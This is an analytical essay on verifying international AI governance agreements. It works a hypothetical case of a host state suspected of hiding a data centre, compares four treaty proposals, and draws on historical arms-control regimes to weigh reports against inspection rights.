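Suppose a host under these rules declares five sites with 71,000 chips each. It also declares one training run of 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which occupied one site for 90 days. A member state then gives the supervising body power data showing a steady load of 40 MW at an undeclared industrial estate. At 1.4 kW per chip, that load could power about 28,600 AI chips.

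Smelters also draw steady power, so a large, steady load may not be a hidden site. If the check has the same error rates as in the earlier example and 5 per cent of hosts have a hidden site, a flagged host has a 24 per cent chance of having one. The body can therefore say only that it has found a large load it can't explain.

The supervising body asks the host state who owns the buildings, what they produce and how much, and asks it to confirm that its list of sites is complete. These questions are better than asking whether the host has a secret data centre, because the answers contain details that outsiders can check.

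The host replies within five days that the site is an aluminium smelter producing 25,000 tonnes a year. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 MWh of electricity, so a smelter drawing 40 MW should produce about that much. It would need nearly 50,000 tonnes a year of alumina, the raw material, or about 2,000 lorry-loads. Satellite pictures show lorries, but the satellite passes too rarely for anyone to count them.

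An answer that fits the power data could be true, but a host hiding a data centre would also choose an answer that fits. If nine in ten innocent hosts and eight in ten guilty ones could give such an answer, receiving it lowers the body's estimate of the chance of a hidden data centre only from 24 to 22 per cent.

The body next asks the host to prove that its record of the declared training run is accurate. The host takes its files to a neutral computing cluster, where 300 randomly chosen segments of the run all match the record. The body can now be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of the record is false. It has learned nothing about the smelter, so the estimate stays at 22 per cent. No cryptographic proof can show that a building contains no chips. Chip makers' sales records would help more, but this host also makes its own chips.

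The host has no duty to admit anyone, but it might volunteer managed access. Suppose 70 per cent of innocent hosts would open the whole site the next day, but only 10 per cent of guilty ones would. The offer alone would then cut the chance of a hidden data centre to about 4 per cent.

This host instead invites two technicians to see one of the three halls in four weeks. If 30 per cent of innocent hosts and 40 per cent of guilty ones would make such an offer, the chance that this host is guilty rises to 27 per cent. Four weeks is also long enough to empty the building, by removing about 130 servers a day at eight chips to a server. The MIRI draft allows 24 hours from the decision to inspect until entry, and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime.

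The technicians find working furnaces that account for 15 MW, so they can confirm that someone was smelting aluminium in that hall on that day. The remaining 25 MW could supply either more furnaces or nearly 18,000 chips in the other two halls. The visit has reduced the possible size of a hidden cluster, but it gives little evidence about whether one exists, because the host chose the hall.

*Referral to member states.* About two months after the first query, the body reports to its members. It can say that the declared run was almost certainly genuine, that 25 MW remains unexplained, and that the host has not opened two halls, but not that the host has broken the agreement. It should also say that it still puts the chance of a hidden data centre at roughly one in four.

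The members now have to decide whether two closed halls justify a penalty. They can also ask their intelligence agencies a much narrower question than before. But if the site held 28,600 chips when the body sent its query, those chips could have performed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by now.

### What four proposals offer instead

The host state with five sites never had to open the other two halls. Four proposals differ on whether it should have to open them, whether its consent would matter, and what would happen if it refused.

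The broadest study comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements into five types: transferring knowledge, transferring resources, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating how AI is developed and used. It finds that pooling can be verified today, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to see where shared resources go. This is somewhat encouraging for the Intelsat-style plans, provided that their treaties include a duty to inform members.

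Reporting on AI risks is a form of knowledge transfer. Harack and colleagues note that states have failed to report consistently to the World Health Organization during major health emergencies, although its rules require them to. The researchers judge that rules on data-centre computing are impossible to verify today but could be verified after about five years of serious effort. That forecast assumes that the parties inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously, so it doesn't apply to a host state that refuses inspections.

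Harack and colleagues leave open how much certainty states need. They imagine a flawless system that covers 80 per cent of a host's chips, and say that the purpose of the agreement determines how much the other 20 per cent should worry anyone. In the five-site example, perfect checks at the declared sites would cover about 93 per cent of the chips if the sixth site were real. That coverage might satisfy a government worried about the host's total computing power, but not one trying to prevent a single forbidden model.

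Harack and colleagues describe indirect verification, in which an international body checks a country's own regulator instead of its data centres. A host that refused foreign inspectors might accept this. But the regulator would answer to the government being supervised, as the Soviet whaling inspectors did. They take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, and leave most enforcement questions aside.

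Scher and colleagues leave a host much less choice. Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford study, so the two aren't fully independent. A country that joined their treaty would accept continuous on-site monitoring. A country that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members. A member that left would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Penalties would range from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

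The council would need consensus to find a violation, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. But any member with credible evidence could take "protective actions" first, and the council would review them afterwards. Those actions could include an air strike, and a 27 per cent chance of a hidden data centre would be a dangerous basis for one. The drafters admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and a government that refuses inspectors is unlikely to sign a treaty that lets others bomb its data centres.

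Leklem and Maheshwari's proposal, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, puts remote monitoring before inspections. A worldwide network would collect power-grid data, chip-export records, patterns in the use of cloud services and any measurements operators volunteer. Anomalies would trigger inspections automatically. Leklem and Maheshwari compare the network with the 337 facilities planned to detect nuclear tests.

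The network could still operate if a host refused inspections, but it would depend more on the host's cooperation than the comparison with detecting nuclear tests suggests. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, whereas a grid operator can withhold its data and a company can stop volunteering measurements. Leklem and Maheshwari set aside whether states would agree to such a treaty, and they don't propose sanctions.

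Stauffacher's scheme, published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, would require the least of host states. It borrows from the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. Binding rules would cover loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. States would also cooperate voluntarily, for example by using common forms to report incidents, and national governments would decide everything else.

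The binding rules would apply only to models above a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed exceptional capabilities. The suspected sixth site, with all 28,600 chips, would need about 100 days to reach the lower figure and nearly three years to reach the upper one. It would pass the legal limit in the MIRI draft in about a day. The same unexplained load could therefore be an emergency under the MIRI draft but of no concern under these rules.

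Stauffacher uses "access" to mean access to AI technology for countries that can't build it themselves. He argues that most governments will reject binding rules without it, and warns that many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never delivered the peaceful technology they promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Offering access could bring more members into a supervising body, but it gives a leading host little reason to be honest, because the host would be providing the benefits. The scheme has no inspections or sanctions, so it would need some other way to establish whether a developer had crossed the threshold.

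### Should states start with reports alone?

Supporters of starting without inspection rights can point out that many arms treaties began with lists of weapons. The naval powers exchanged inventories of their large warships in 1922, long before states accepted on-site inspectors. Reports backed by regular hashes of the host's records would give the supervising body a baseline for later inspections. Handling those reports would also train its staff and build working contacts with the host.

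Scher and colleagues sketch a path of this kind, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and limited disclosures. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and the locations of their data centres, and warn each other of large training runs. Limits and verification would come later. Scher and colleagues also warn that phasing in controls gives states more opportunity to hide chips, and that if declarations were voluntary, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding them.

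Critics of starting with weak supervision also object that governments may relax because a supervising body exists, even if it can't see much, and that those that wanted a stronger system may lose the pressure they need to get one. Past regimes give some idea of how long it takes to gain stronger access.

| Regime | Began with | Stronger access | Wait | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial supervision | Reports, 1921 | UN visits, from 1946 | About 25 years | A world war and a new organisation |
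| Whaling | Reports and national inspectors, 1946 | Foreign observers, 1972 | 26 years | The collapse of whale stocks |
| Nuclear safeguards | Checks on declared material, 1970 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 27 years | The discovery of Iraq's programme |
| US–Soviet missiles | Satellites, 1972 | Inspections, 1987 | 15 years | A new Soviet leader |
| Biological weapons | Annual returns, 1986 | None so far | 40 years | – |

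Four of the five regimes eventually gained stronger access despite a weak start. But they waited at least 15 years, and it usually took a crisis or a change of leadership. None of the four got it simply by building trust through good reporting. Holding out for inspections also takes time, and the 1991 START treaty followed nine years of intermittent negotiation.

In past cases, the amount of false assurance a supervisor gave depended on how much people respected it. The IAEA's clean findings gave little hint of Iraq's weapons programme, and Britain used the League Commission's approval to defend its policy in Palestine. By contrast, the Soviet Union's biological returns can't have reassured many people, because Western governments already had other reasons for suspicion. A respected AI body would therefore have to be especially careful about its praise. If it announced that five sites were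 in order, it should say just as prominently that it had no means of searching for others.

The 1963 test ban is the best evidence that a partial agreement can take away pressure for a fuller one. It stopped most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but underground testing went on. Still, the alternative in 1963 may have been no treaty. The evidence from biological weapons points the other way. Governments spent years in the 1990s negotiating a stronger system even though they already had the annual returns, and there is little sign that the talks failed because anyone thought the returns were enough.

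Delay could do much more harm with AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Five more years at that rate would cut it by a factor of 243, so work that now needs the 28,600 chips of the suspected sixth site would need about 118. Inspectors who then won the right to enter would be looking for a room instead of a large building. After 15 years, the shortest wait in the table, they would probably have nothing distinctive to look for.

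States that start with reports could try to shorten the wait for a right of access by writing that step into the agreement. The MIRI draft has a review conference every three years, but a review can end without a decision. A stronger rule would end the arrangement after three years unless members had added a right of access. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a member can block verification and keep the treaty as it is. With an expiry date, a host that blocked access would lose whatever it gained from the agreement. If it gained nothing it valued, it could wait for the three years to run out.
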